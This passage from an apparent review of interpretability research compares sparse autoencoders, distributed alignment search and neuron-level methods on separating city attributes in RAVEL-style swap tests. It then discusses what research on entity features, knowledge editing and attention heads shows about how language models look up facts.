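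A swap that works only some of the time scores no better. If the model gives Tokyo's answer with probability $p$ and Paris's answer otherwise, whatever the question, then Cause is $p$ and Iso is $1-p$:

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(p + (1 - p)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The result is the same for every $p$, including zero, so an intervention that does nothing also scores 0.5. The score can exceed 0.5 without any separation when the two cities share an attribute. For example, a swap between Paris and Lyon can't make the language wrong, because both cities speak French. But to do well on cities that differ, a method needs features that represent the country separately from the city.

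The Golden Gate Bridge feature can still count as an entity feature, but a single feature for the whole bridge can't keep the bridge's location separate from its colour or opening date.

### Distributed alignment search

A low score could mean that a dictionary has the wrong features, or that the model doesn't keep the attributes apart in the first place. To tell these apart, researchers compare dictionaries with distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that learns directions specifically for the swap. It starts with $k$ random directions at right angles to one another. It replaces the part of the base activation that lies along them with the corresponding part of the source activation, and compares the model's answer with the desired one. Gradient descent then adjusts the directions to make the desired answer more likely, without changing the language model. If the rows of the matrix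 $W$ are the $k$ directions, each of length one, the new activation is

$$x' = x_{\text{base}} - W^{\top}W x_{\text{base}} + W^{\top}W x_{\text{source}}$$

The original DAS trains only for Cause, so its directions may change other attributes along with the target. Huang and colleagues added a penalty for changing the other attributes and called the result multi-task DAS, or MDAS.

### Results on Llama 2 7B

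RAVEL covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each of its 3,552 cities has a country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. To test Meta's Llama 2 7B, Huang and colleagues kept only the entities and prompts on which the model did best. This left 800 cities, on which the model was 97% accurate, so a wrong answer after a swap was usually due to the swap.

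The sparse autoencoders had 16,384 features and were trained on Wikipedia sentences that mentioned the entities. A linear classifier selected the features that best predicted each attribute. On entities held out from training, these features had an average Disentangle score of 0.486 over the five types, compared with 0.565 for DAS, 0.601 for MDAS and 0.405 for swapping the whole activation.

The dictionary's average is about what an intervention with no effect would score. The separate scores for cities show how it got there.

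| Target attribute | Cause, dictionary | Iso, dictionary | Cause, MDAS | Iso, MDAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Continent | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Language | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Average of all six | 0.24 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.90 |

The country features usually changed the country but disturbed more than half of the answers about other attributes. The language features disturbed very little, but they changed the language only 5% of the time. MDAS changed the country about as often as the dictionary did and left the other attributes unchanged twice as often.

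The experiment put the dictionary at a disadvantage in two ways. The classifier chose features by how well they predict an attribute, and Guo and colleagues later showed that such features are often not the ones that change the answer most. The swap also replaced the activation with a reconstruction and dropped the reconstruction error, while the other methods in the comparison can convert their features back into an activation without any loss.

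### Country against continent in GPT-2

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, removed the handicap in how features were chosen. They trained a mask, a set of switches that determine whether the intervention swaps each feature or leaves it alone. Training adjusts the switches according to the model's answers, so it selects features for their effects on those answers.

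GPT-2 small does poorly on geography, so the researchers put five worked examples in each prompt. They kept only the 40 cities with single-token names for which the model gave the correct country and continent. They tested four public dictionaries: one from OpenAI, one from Joseph Bloom and two from Apollo Research. For comparison, they applied the same kind of mask to neurons (their term for the individual numbers in the residual stream vector) and used DAS as the upper reference point.

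These are the results at layer 1 when the target was the country:

| Units swapped | Country changed correctly | Continent stayed the same | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| OpenAI dictionary | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| Neurons | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Apollo dictionaries | 0.84 and 0.86 | 0.24 and 0.33 | 0.54 and 0.59 |
| Bloom dictionary | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.43 |

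At layer 5, the OpenAI dictionary scored 0.70, slightly below the neurons at 0.73, and DAS again scored 0.94.

The neurons hardly separated the two attributes, despite averaging 0.7. The mask for the country swapped 89% of them, so it replaced nearly the whole activation. The test used all 1,600 ordered pairs of the 40 cities, including pairs on the same continent, where the continent stays correct even if it is swapped too. If a little under half of the pairs share a continent, swapping everything would also score about 0.7. The OpenAI dictionary scored about the same.

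The reconstructions also lost some of the information GPT-2 uses to answer correctly. With no swap, replacing the activation with the OpenAI reconstruction at layer 1 preserved 95% of the correct answers, while the Bloom reconstruction preserved only about half. A dictionary can't pass a test of changing the country if its reconstruction has already lost the information about the country.

The high DAS scores are still encouraging for sparse autoencoders, because they show that GPT-2 represents country and continent along largely separate directions. Chaudhary and Geiger point out that a dictionary whose features covered those directions could do as well as DAS.

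### SAEBench and its ceiling of 0.87

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) made RAVEL one of eight tests for comparing dictionaries. They trained more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and the smaller Pythia-160M. For the swaps, they used cities (country, continent and language) and Nobel laureates (country of birth, field and gender). They trained a mask for both Cause and Iso. MDAS combined with a mask reached a Disentangle score of 0.87, which serves as the ceiling for the dictionaries.

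None of the designs reached the ceiling. Matryoshka dictionaries, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, did best at the usual 40 to 200 active features per token. Scores generally improved with more active features, and dictionaries with more than 400 had an advantage on the test. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a dictionary with few active features has to combine several concepts in each one. A feature for a whole city would be an extreme case, since that one feature would represent the city's country, language and continent.

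They also found that adding the reconstruction error back after the swap lowered the Disentangle score, often by about 0.02, so they left it out, although steering usually adds it back. The score probably drops because the error for Paris still contains some information about France, which works against the change to Japan.

### MIB and the comparison with neurons

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison in *MIB*, using existing public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tried several layers and two token positions. Half the questions were about the target attribute, which should change, and half were about another attribute, which should not. The table gives the score at the best layer.

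| Units swapped | Gemma: continent | Gemma: country | Gemma: language | Llama: continent | Llama: country | Llama: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Neurons, with a mask | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Dictionary features, with a mask | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Whole activation | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

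The features beat the neurons by one point on two of the six targets and lost on the other four. For the country in Gemma and the language in Llama, they did no better than swapping the whole activation. This is a poor result because the neurons here are axes of the residual stream, which in theory have no special meaning and should be easy to beat.

DAS also scored well below 0.87 on the country and the language. The two ceilings aren't directly comparable, because the benchmarks used different entities and training procedures, and Mueller and colleagues didn't search exhaustively for the best settings. The best attainable score therefore isn't known exactly for any of these models.

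### Trained dictionaries against random ones

Results from 2026 came closer to the ceiling but also raised doubts about what the score measures. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports a Disentangle score of 0.717 (Cause 0.698, Iso 0.736) for dictionaries for the middle of Gemma 2 2B. The scores are averages over five training runs on whitened activations, which are rescaled to vary equally in every direction. Unlike the features in the 2024 dictionary for Llama 2, these features changed the target attribute most of the time.

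More training data doesn't seem to help much. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports scores between 0.61 and 0.66 for dictionaries trained on 5 million to 500 million tokens.

A more serious problem is that a dictionary can score well without learning its directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested dictionaries whose feature directions stayed at their random starting values while the rest of the autoencoder trained. These dictionaries scored 0.57 to 0.62 on RAVEL, about the same as fully trained ones. With enough random directions, some combination will roughly cover the part of the activation that carries the country, and the trained mask can find that combination. A moderate score may therefore be due more to the mask than to the dictionary.

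An earlier paper, *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024), found a similar pattern on a different task, in which GPT-2 must identify which of two people receives an object. Dictionaries trained only on text from that task were much better for editing the model's answers than dictionaries with random directions. But general-purpose dictionaries, the kind researchers use to look for entity features, did no better than the random ones.

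### Is a trained method a fair comparison?

DAS learns its directions from the answers that will be scored as correct in the test, whereas a dictionary learns only from activations, without a list of countries. Mueller and colleagues therefore call DAS's lead unsurprising and treat DAS as an upper bound. DAS also learns new directions for each attribute, while the same dictionary has to work for all of them.

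DAS also has a lot of freedom, because Huang and colleagues let it use up to 2,048 of Llama 2's 4,096 dimensions, and the larger sizes usually worked best. With that many dimensions, training might find directions that produce the right answer by a route the model doesn't normally take. Testing on new cities guards against directions that only memorise the training examples, but it can't rule out such routes. A high DAS score is good evidence that the attributes can be changed separately, but weaker evidence that the model itself handles them separately.

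The comparison with neurons avoids most of this dispute, because a mask selects the units in both cases and neither set comes from labelled examples. Neurons have one advantage, since together they contain the whole activation, while a dictionary leaves some of it in the reconstruction error.

Results from a newer method suggest that dictionaries may fall short partly because they assume a concept has the same direction everywhere in the activation space, and not only because they are trained without labels. A city's language, for instance, might lie along different directions for European and Asian cities. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) divide the space into as many as 32,000 regions, also without labels. They describe each activation by its region and its position along ten directions specific to that region. On MIB's tasks, this method did better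 than sparse autoencoders and was often competitive with DAS. It also beat masks over neurons on five of eight tasks.

### Attributes that are tied together in the model

Even a perfect method would fail if the model didn't store the attributes separately. A city's country determines its continent, so a model could save space by storing only "France" with Paris and inferring "Europe" in a later layer. Changing the country to Japan would then change the continent to Asia, and no choice of features at the earlier layer could prevent it. RAVEL would count this as a failure of isolation, although a sensible reader told that Paris is in Japan would also conclude that it is in Asia.

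Attributes can also be linked because their values share words. Many time zones in the dataset begin with a continent, as in "Asia/Shanghai". When Huang and colleagues trained DAS to change only the continent, the directions it found also changed the time zone 62% of the time.

MDAS could separate continent from language and, for the most part, from the other attributes, so Llama 2 apparently doesn't rely on country alone to find the continent. But even MDAS could not isolate country from language, or latitude from longitude. All five supervised methods tested had trouble with these pairs, which suggests that the cause is in the model. Changing Paris's country to Japan while keeping its language French is therefore one of the hardest versions of the test.

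How closely attributes are tied together also depends on the layer. When MDAS changed the country in Llama 2, the Iso score, which measures how well other attributes are preserved, rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, halfway through the model. A dictionary trained on too early a layer may therefore fail to separate the attributes.

A dictionary can also combine attributes that the model represents separately. Through feature absorption, a feature for India may include the direction for Asia, so swapping it would change the continent as well. This would help explain why Matryoshka dictionaries, which have less absorption, do well on RAVEL. But absorption is probably not the main obstacle. The training method in *C²R* (2026) reduced both absorption and splitting, yet its RAVEL score was about the same as an ordinary dictionary's.

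### From small models to deployed ones

All of these tests used models far smaller than the ones companies deploy as assistants. The largest, Llama 3.1 8B, has 8 billion parameters, and GPT-2 small has about 117 million.

The argument about entity features applies to models of any size, because a feature that changes every attribute of a city together will score about 0.5 in any model. The tests also show that changing one answer doesn't establish that a feature carries only one attribute. The same is true of the swaps in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

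The scores may not carry over to Sonnet. A larger model might represent country and language more separately because its training data includes more text about places where they differ, such as Quebec. Sonnet's dictionaries are also much larger than most of those in these tests, which could raise or lower the scores. A larger dictionary has room for more specific attributes, but Karvonen and colleagues found that most designs became worse at separating concepts as they grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. Huang and colleagues recommend repeating the test on each new model. Only Anthropic can do this for Claude, because the swaps require access to the model's activations.

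## Whether entity features explain how a fact is looked up

When researchers swap part of the activation on "Paris" and the model's answer changes from France to Japan, they learn that this part carries the country at that layer, but not how earlier layers turned the tokens of the city's name into information about the city.

An entity feature responds to, for example, the Eiffel Tower, while an attribute feature responds to France, whatever brought France up. The lookup is the computation that produces information about France because the text named the Eiffel Tower. Suppose a dictionary for layer 10 has an active feature for the tower and a dictionary for layer 20 has one for France. The model may have looked up the country from the tower's name, or attention may have copied it from the word "French" earlier in the text. The two dictionaries don't show which happened, because the lookup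 happens in the attention and MLP weights between the two layers.

### Whether a dictionary can have a feature for a fact

A feature that is active on sentences saying that the Eiffel Tower is in France may only detect that statement in the model's input, without helping the model to produce it.

A transcoder feature is a better candidate for explaining how a fact is looked up, because it reads from an MLP's input and writes to its output. If it detected the direction for the Eiffel Tower and added the direction for France, it would perform the lookup for the fact that the tower is in France. If it also added directions for Paris, iron and Gustave Eiffel, it would represent the model's knowledge of the tower in general. Ablating a feature for only the tower's country should make the model unable to recall that country, while it can still name the tower's city and place Bordeaux in France.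 The experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku did not include such a test.

Features for single facts would also be very hard to find. In the largest Sonnet dictionary, a name had an even chance of having a feature if it came up about once in 12 million tokens. If one in fifty mentions of a landmark that common concerns its country, that fact comes up once in 600 million tokens. If the same threshold applied to facts, this one would be fifty times too rare to have an even chance of a feature. It makes more sense to look for entities and attributes in the activations, and for the facts that connect them in the weights.

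### From the name to the answer

Much of the later work on factual recall builds on a 2023 account by Geva and colleagues. For both GPT-2 and GPT-J, they collected about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which continues with "Apple". They stopped the final token from attending to the entity's name in a few neighbouring layers at a time. In the middle and upper layers, this reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt reduced it by 35% to 45%, with the greatest effect in earlier layers.

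The group converted the vector at the name's last token into vocabulary scores, as the model does after its last layer, to find out what information it contained. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The group then counted how many of the top 50 tokens, leaving out common words, appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the entity. This share rose through the layers to nearly half. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs lowered it by about 88%, while doing the same to attention lowered it by less than 30%.

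The early MLPs therefore seem to add information about the entity to the last token of its name. This information can be loosely related to the entity without being true of it. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

Attention then brings the right attribute to the end of the prompt. In 68% of the GPT-2 prompts, the output of at least one attention layer at the final token ranked the answer above every other token, compared with 31% for MLPs. When attention ranked the answer first, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the vector for the name, so attention was not just copying the most prominent attribute.

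Some facts seem to be stored in the attention weights. An attention layer consists of several heads, each with its own weights. Geva and colleagues examined cases where attention ranked the answer first. In 30% of these cases in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, they found a head whose weights alone linked a token of the name to the answer. Searching only the MLPs for facts would miss these links.

### Where a model stores a fact and where an edit works

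In the earlier paper *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng and colleagues tried to locate facts inside a model. They disturbed the tokens of a prompt and looked for internal activations that brought back the original answer when restored. The results suggested that the facts were located in MLPs in the middle layers. The group then edited these MLPs' weights to make the model give a different attribute, and a later version of the method changed up to 10,000 facts.

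Hase and colleagues found that they could also change a fact by editing weights where it did not appear to be stored, which weakens the support that the earlier edits seemed to give for its location. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* points out that a successful edit alone doesn't show that the chosen component was necessary, that it was the best one to edit, or that edits work better where the evidence for a location is stronger.

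A simple linear memory illustrates how an edit can succeed in the wrong place. Let each entity have a vector $k_i$ of length one, and each attribute a vector $v_i$. A single matrix can store all the pairs as a sum:

$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}, \qquad W k_j = v_j + \sum_{i \neq j} (k_i \cdot k_j)\, v_i$$

If the entity vectors are nearly at right angles, the right-hand sum is small and the matrix returns approximately the correct attribute. Every fact is spread over the whole matrix, so no single weight stores the Eiffel Tower's country. Adding $u k_j^{\top}$ to the matrix changes the result for entity $j$ to about $v_j + u$. The old attribute is still present, but a large enough $u$ outweighs it. The residual stream sums the outputs of all layers, so another layer could add $u$ to the same effect, even if it played no part in the original lookup.

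*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) mentions a similar criticism of the original editing method, that it may only insert a "loud" fact. The same caution applies to features. If adding a strong Japan direction makes a model answer "Japan", that doesn't show that the model normally finds a city's country at that layer.

*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) proves that the number of associations an associative memory can store grows in proportion to its number of parameters, for both linear and MLP versions. It also proves that a large enough transformer with one attention layer and one MLP can solve an artificial recall task perfectly. These proofs show that a model could store facts this way, but they do not establish that trained language models do.

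### Several contributions to one answer

Geva and colleagues described attention as selecting the attribute the question asks for. Chughtai and colleagues found a less selective process in Pythia 2.8B, an open-weight model. They measured how much each attention head directly raised or lowered the logit of each possible answer, and split this contribution by the tokens the head read from. On prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", they found four kinds of contribution.

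| Component | Main source of information | What it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | The entity's name | Attributes of the entity, such as Italy and Rome |
| Relation heads | The words for the relation | Many possible answers, such as Italy and Spain |
| Mixed heads | Both | Attributes of the entity and possible answers |
| MLPs at the final token | Probably the relation | Many possible answers |

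Suppose the name adds 2 logits each to Italy and Rome, and the relation adds 2 each to Italy and Spain. Italy gains 4 logits, while Rome and Spain gain 2 each. If all three started equally probable, Italy becomes about seven times as probable as either of the others, although neither the name nor the relation alone would make it more probable than both.

The subject heads can promote an attribute that is irrelevant to the question. On a prompt about Michael Jordan's country, one of them promoted "basketball". This does little harm as long as the other components promote countries.

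The process also runs in one direction, from the entity's name to the attribute. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why a model trained on "A is B" often can't complete "B is A". Completing "B is A" would require a separate lookup that starts from B.

The researchers used a small set of handwritten prompts and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten tokens. They found similar mechanisms in brief tests on other models, but preliminary results suggested that relation heads in larger models depend more on the entity. In the later attribution graph for Michael Jordan's sport, the name and the relation also made separate contributions, which supports the overall finding.

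### Reading the lookup neuron by neuron

None of this explains how the early MLPs get from a name to an attribute. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to work this out in *Fact Finding* (2023) for one kind of fact, whether each of 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football. They also used Pythia 2.8B and found that the account by Geva and colleagues mostly held in that model.

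For athletes with two-token names, the researchers simplified the lookup to two steps. Early attention layers add the embedding of the first name to that of the surname. Five MLP layers then turn the sum into a vector from which a linear classifier can read the sport. This reduced model was 86% accurate on a filtered set of athletes, so they knew where the lookup happened and could inspect every weight involved.

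The first hypothesis was that single neurons detect an athlete's full name and directly promote the sport. Such a neuron would respond to "Michael Jordan" much more than to "Keith Jordan" or "Michael Smith". But the neurons that promoted the sport received inputs that already depended on the combination of first and last names, so earlier neurons had partly combined the names.

Another hypothesis was that the early MLPs give each full name a nearly unique code, which the later ones match to a sport. If the code were arbitrary, a linear classifier should predict the sport no better than chance until the matching begins. Instead, its accuracy improved gradually through the layers that were supposed to produce the code. This ruled out the strict version of the hypothesis, although Nanda and colleagues thought a looser version might be partly true.

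After six or seven months of full-time work, the researchers had essentially given up on a full explanation. They suspected that the intermediate steps have no readable meaning. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help a model work out that George Brett plays baseball, so it has to memorise the two facts separately. Training can store them in any pattern of weights that gives the right results, and little in the process favours a pattern that people can understand.

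This explanation for the failure is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The five layers contain about 50,000 neurons, which the researchers tried to explain using only 1,500 facts. Those neurons also store many other facts, so a pattern might be visible only in a much larger sample. The group had not tried sparse autoencoders. They guessed that a very wide one might learn a feature for Michael Jordan but would not reveal how the MLP weights produced his sport.

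### The argument from entity features

The argument that entity features explain how a model retrieves a fact has four premises:

1. The entity has a feature.
2. The feature affects the model's answer.
3. The effect depends on the relation in the question.
4. Researchers can read the weights that lead from the feature to the attribute.

If all four hold, a researcher could start from the Eiffel Tower feature, follow its connections to France, and explain why a question about the tower's height leads to something other than France.

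### Whether the entity has a feature

Even the largest Sonnet dictionary lacked features for many London boroughs that Sonnet could name. The dictionary may have been too small, or several broader features may together identify the missing boroughs. In the second case, features could still explain how Sonnet looks up a fact about a borough, but the explanation would not rely on a feature specific to that borough.

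A more serious difficulty with famous entities is that, if Geva and colleagues are right, the last token of a name already contains many of the entity's attributes by the middle of the model. Sonnet's dictionaries cover the middle layer, so the Golden Gate Bridge feature may be partly a product of the lookup and not its starting point. Leask and colleagues found features such as "German" and "scientist" inside the direction of an Einstein feature, which fits this possibility. A middle-layer feature could still help explain how the model uses what it has retrieved, but explaining the lookup itself would have to start from features in earlier layers.

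### Whether the feature affects the answer

The Kobe Bryant ablations are good evidence that an entity feature can affect an answer. However, a feature can affect whether a model retrieves facts without encoding any particular fact. Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026), in *MoRFI*, found apparent examples of such features when they trained models on facts that were new to the models.

Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on question sets with between 0% and 100% unknown facts. The more unknown facts the training included, the worse the models did on other questions. Llama answered 33.3% of the development questions correctly after training only on known facts, but 17.8% after training only on unknown ones.

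The researchers then looked in existing dictionaries for features whose activity rose or fell steadily as the share of unknown facts increased. Steering with the best single feature raised Llama's accuracy from 17.8% to 23.8%. For the best features across the three models, 72% to 87% of the recovered answers were ones that the model trained on known facts had also got right. Steering with control features, whose activity had not changed with the training data, mostly made Llama's answers worse.

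Two of the effective Llama features respond to locations in general, and answers to questions about countries and capitals were among those that improved most. A general location feature can't store the country of every entity whose facts the model recovered, so it more likely helps the model reach facts stored elsewhere. This is uncertain, because the best steering strengths pushed the features well beyond their levels in the model trained on known facts. Dimakopoulos and colleagues therefore don't claim to have found the mechanism of forgetting.

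The study examined how learning new facts interferes with old ones. It did not look for features that represent the new facts, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning creates an entity feature or a new connection to an attribute.

The best reply to this objection is to change the model's answer, as Lindsey and colleagues did in Haiku by swapping the state. Generally better access to facts would not have made the model name the new state's capital. The swap is strong evidence that the model uses features for the intermediate entity, Texas, but it doesn't show that the features for Dallas alone determine the state.

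### Whether the effect depends on the relation

On the two Kobe Bryant prompts, the California feature mattered much more for the question about a capital than for the one about a rival. This looks like evidence that the relation determines what the feature does. But the subject heads in Pythia promote the same attributes whatever the question is, which suggests another explanation.

Suppose the California feature always adds 2 to the logit of "Sacramento". On the capital question, Templeton and colleagues measured the difference between the logits of "Sacramento" and "Albany", so ablating the feature would have an effect of 2. On the rival question, they measured the logit of a different answer, "Boston", so the effect would be zero. The feature would appear to depend on the relation even though it added 2 to the "Sacramento" logit both times. Measuring the same pair of answers on both prompts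 would show whether the feature's effect does depend on the relation.

Geva and colleagues' results show that the relation matters at least somewhat. When they let the final token attend only to the tokens of the entity's name, the share of GPT-2 prompts on which attention ranked the answer first fell from 68% to 31.5%. Chughtai and colleagues allow that the relation can change how strongly a subject head attends to the name, even if it doesn't change which attributes the head promotes. A model could therefore draw roughly the same information from the entity whatever the relation, and use the relation to help select the answer.

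A 2026 study tested more directly whether a feature does the same thing in different contexts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* examined features that a trained mask had selected for changing a city's country in Gemma 2 2B. The researchers ablated each feature in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the logits of all tokens changed. They scaled each set of changes to a vector $v_i$ of length one and calculated the average similarity between contexts:

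$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k$$

A feature would score close to 1 if it always promoted "France" over the same alternatives, and close to 0 if its effects in different contexts were unrelated. The researchers also looked for weaker patterns, in which a feature's effects vary but stay within a few directions.

| Dictionary type | Features with enough data | Features with one consistent direction | Share with effects in a few directions |
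|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 14.0% |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 36.3% |
| Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 30.3% |

Hardly any of the features had one consistent effect. A feature might activate on France in every context, yet ablating it could make the model more likely to output another country on one prompt and another language on the next. Researchers therefore can't infer what a feature does from what activates it, even when the feature has a clear subject.

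These numbers would look better if they covered only the most important features. The mask chose 12,900 of the ReLU dictionary's roughly 65,000 features, and many of them probably have little to do with countries. The features' effects may depend on the relation, but these results don't show that, because the contexts also differ in wording and in the city they mention.

### Whether researchers can read the weights

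Attribution graphs already show connections between features, such as those from Dallas to Texas in Haiku. But each graph covers only one prompt and holds the model's attention patterns fixed. A general explanation would use the weights to predict what a feature does before anyone runs a prompt.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, try to predict this for existing dictionaries. They compare a feature's encoder weights with the embedding of every input token, which shows which tokens should activate it. They also compare its direction with the weights that produce the logits, which shows which output tokens it should promote. If $W_E$ and $W_U$ each have one row per token, the scores for feature $i$ are, leaving out a normalisation step,

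$$r_i = W_E\, w_i, \qquad p_i = W_U\, d_i$$

where $w_i$ is the feature's encoder weights and $d_i$ its direction. A feature passes their test for a clear meaning if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and the scores concentrate on a small number of tokens. On the output side, about a quarter of the features in the Gemma 2 dictionaries passed.

Ablation confirmed these predictions in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Removing a feature that had passed changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model. Removing a comparison feature active at the same position changed the logit by 0.02 to 0.13.

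Liu and Deng also calculated how a feature should influence the next attention layer. Some features make a token attract attention from later tokens, and others determine which earlier tokens it attends to. In at least 88% of pairs, ablating these features changed attention more than ablating comparison features did. This matters for factual recall because attribution graphs can't explain why the end of a prompt attends to the entity's name.

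The method doesn't yet show how a model gets from an entity to its attributes. It compares features with single tokens, but many names have several. An Eiffel Tower feature that promoted "Paris", "France" and "iron" would also fail the test for a clear meaning, because the words are spelled differently. More importantly, the calculations cover direct connections to the vocabulary and the next attention layer but leave out the MLPs, which seem to add most of the information about an entity to the model's representation of its name.

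Transcoders cover the MLPs and could make the lookup easier to interpret than individual neurons do. If a transcoder feature read the direction for Michael Jordan and wrote the direction for basketball, it would describe the link that Nanda and colleagues could not find in the neurons. But a transcoder is trained to imitate the MLP's output, which the MLP may produce through different steps. In that case, the feature would usefully summarize what the MLP does but not explain how its weights do it.

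Such a summary may be enough for many purposes. Nanda and colleagues recommend treating the early lookup as a table that maps a name to a vector of attributes, then studying how later layers use that vector. Entity and attribute features are well suited to that task. They limit this advice to simple facts about a named entity and expect that facts requiring several steps may work differently. In Haiku's route from Dallas through Texas to Austin, for example, an intermediate step had a readable meaning.
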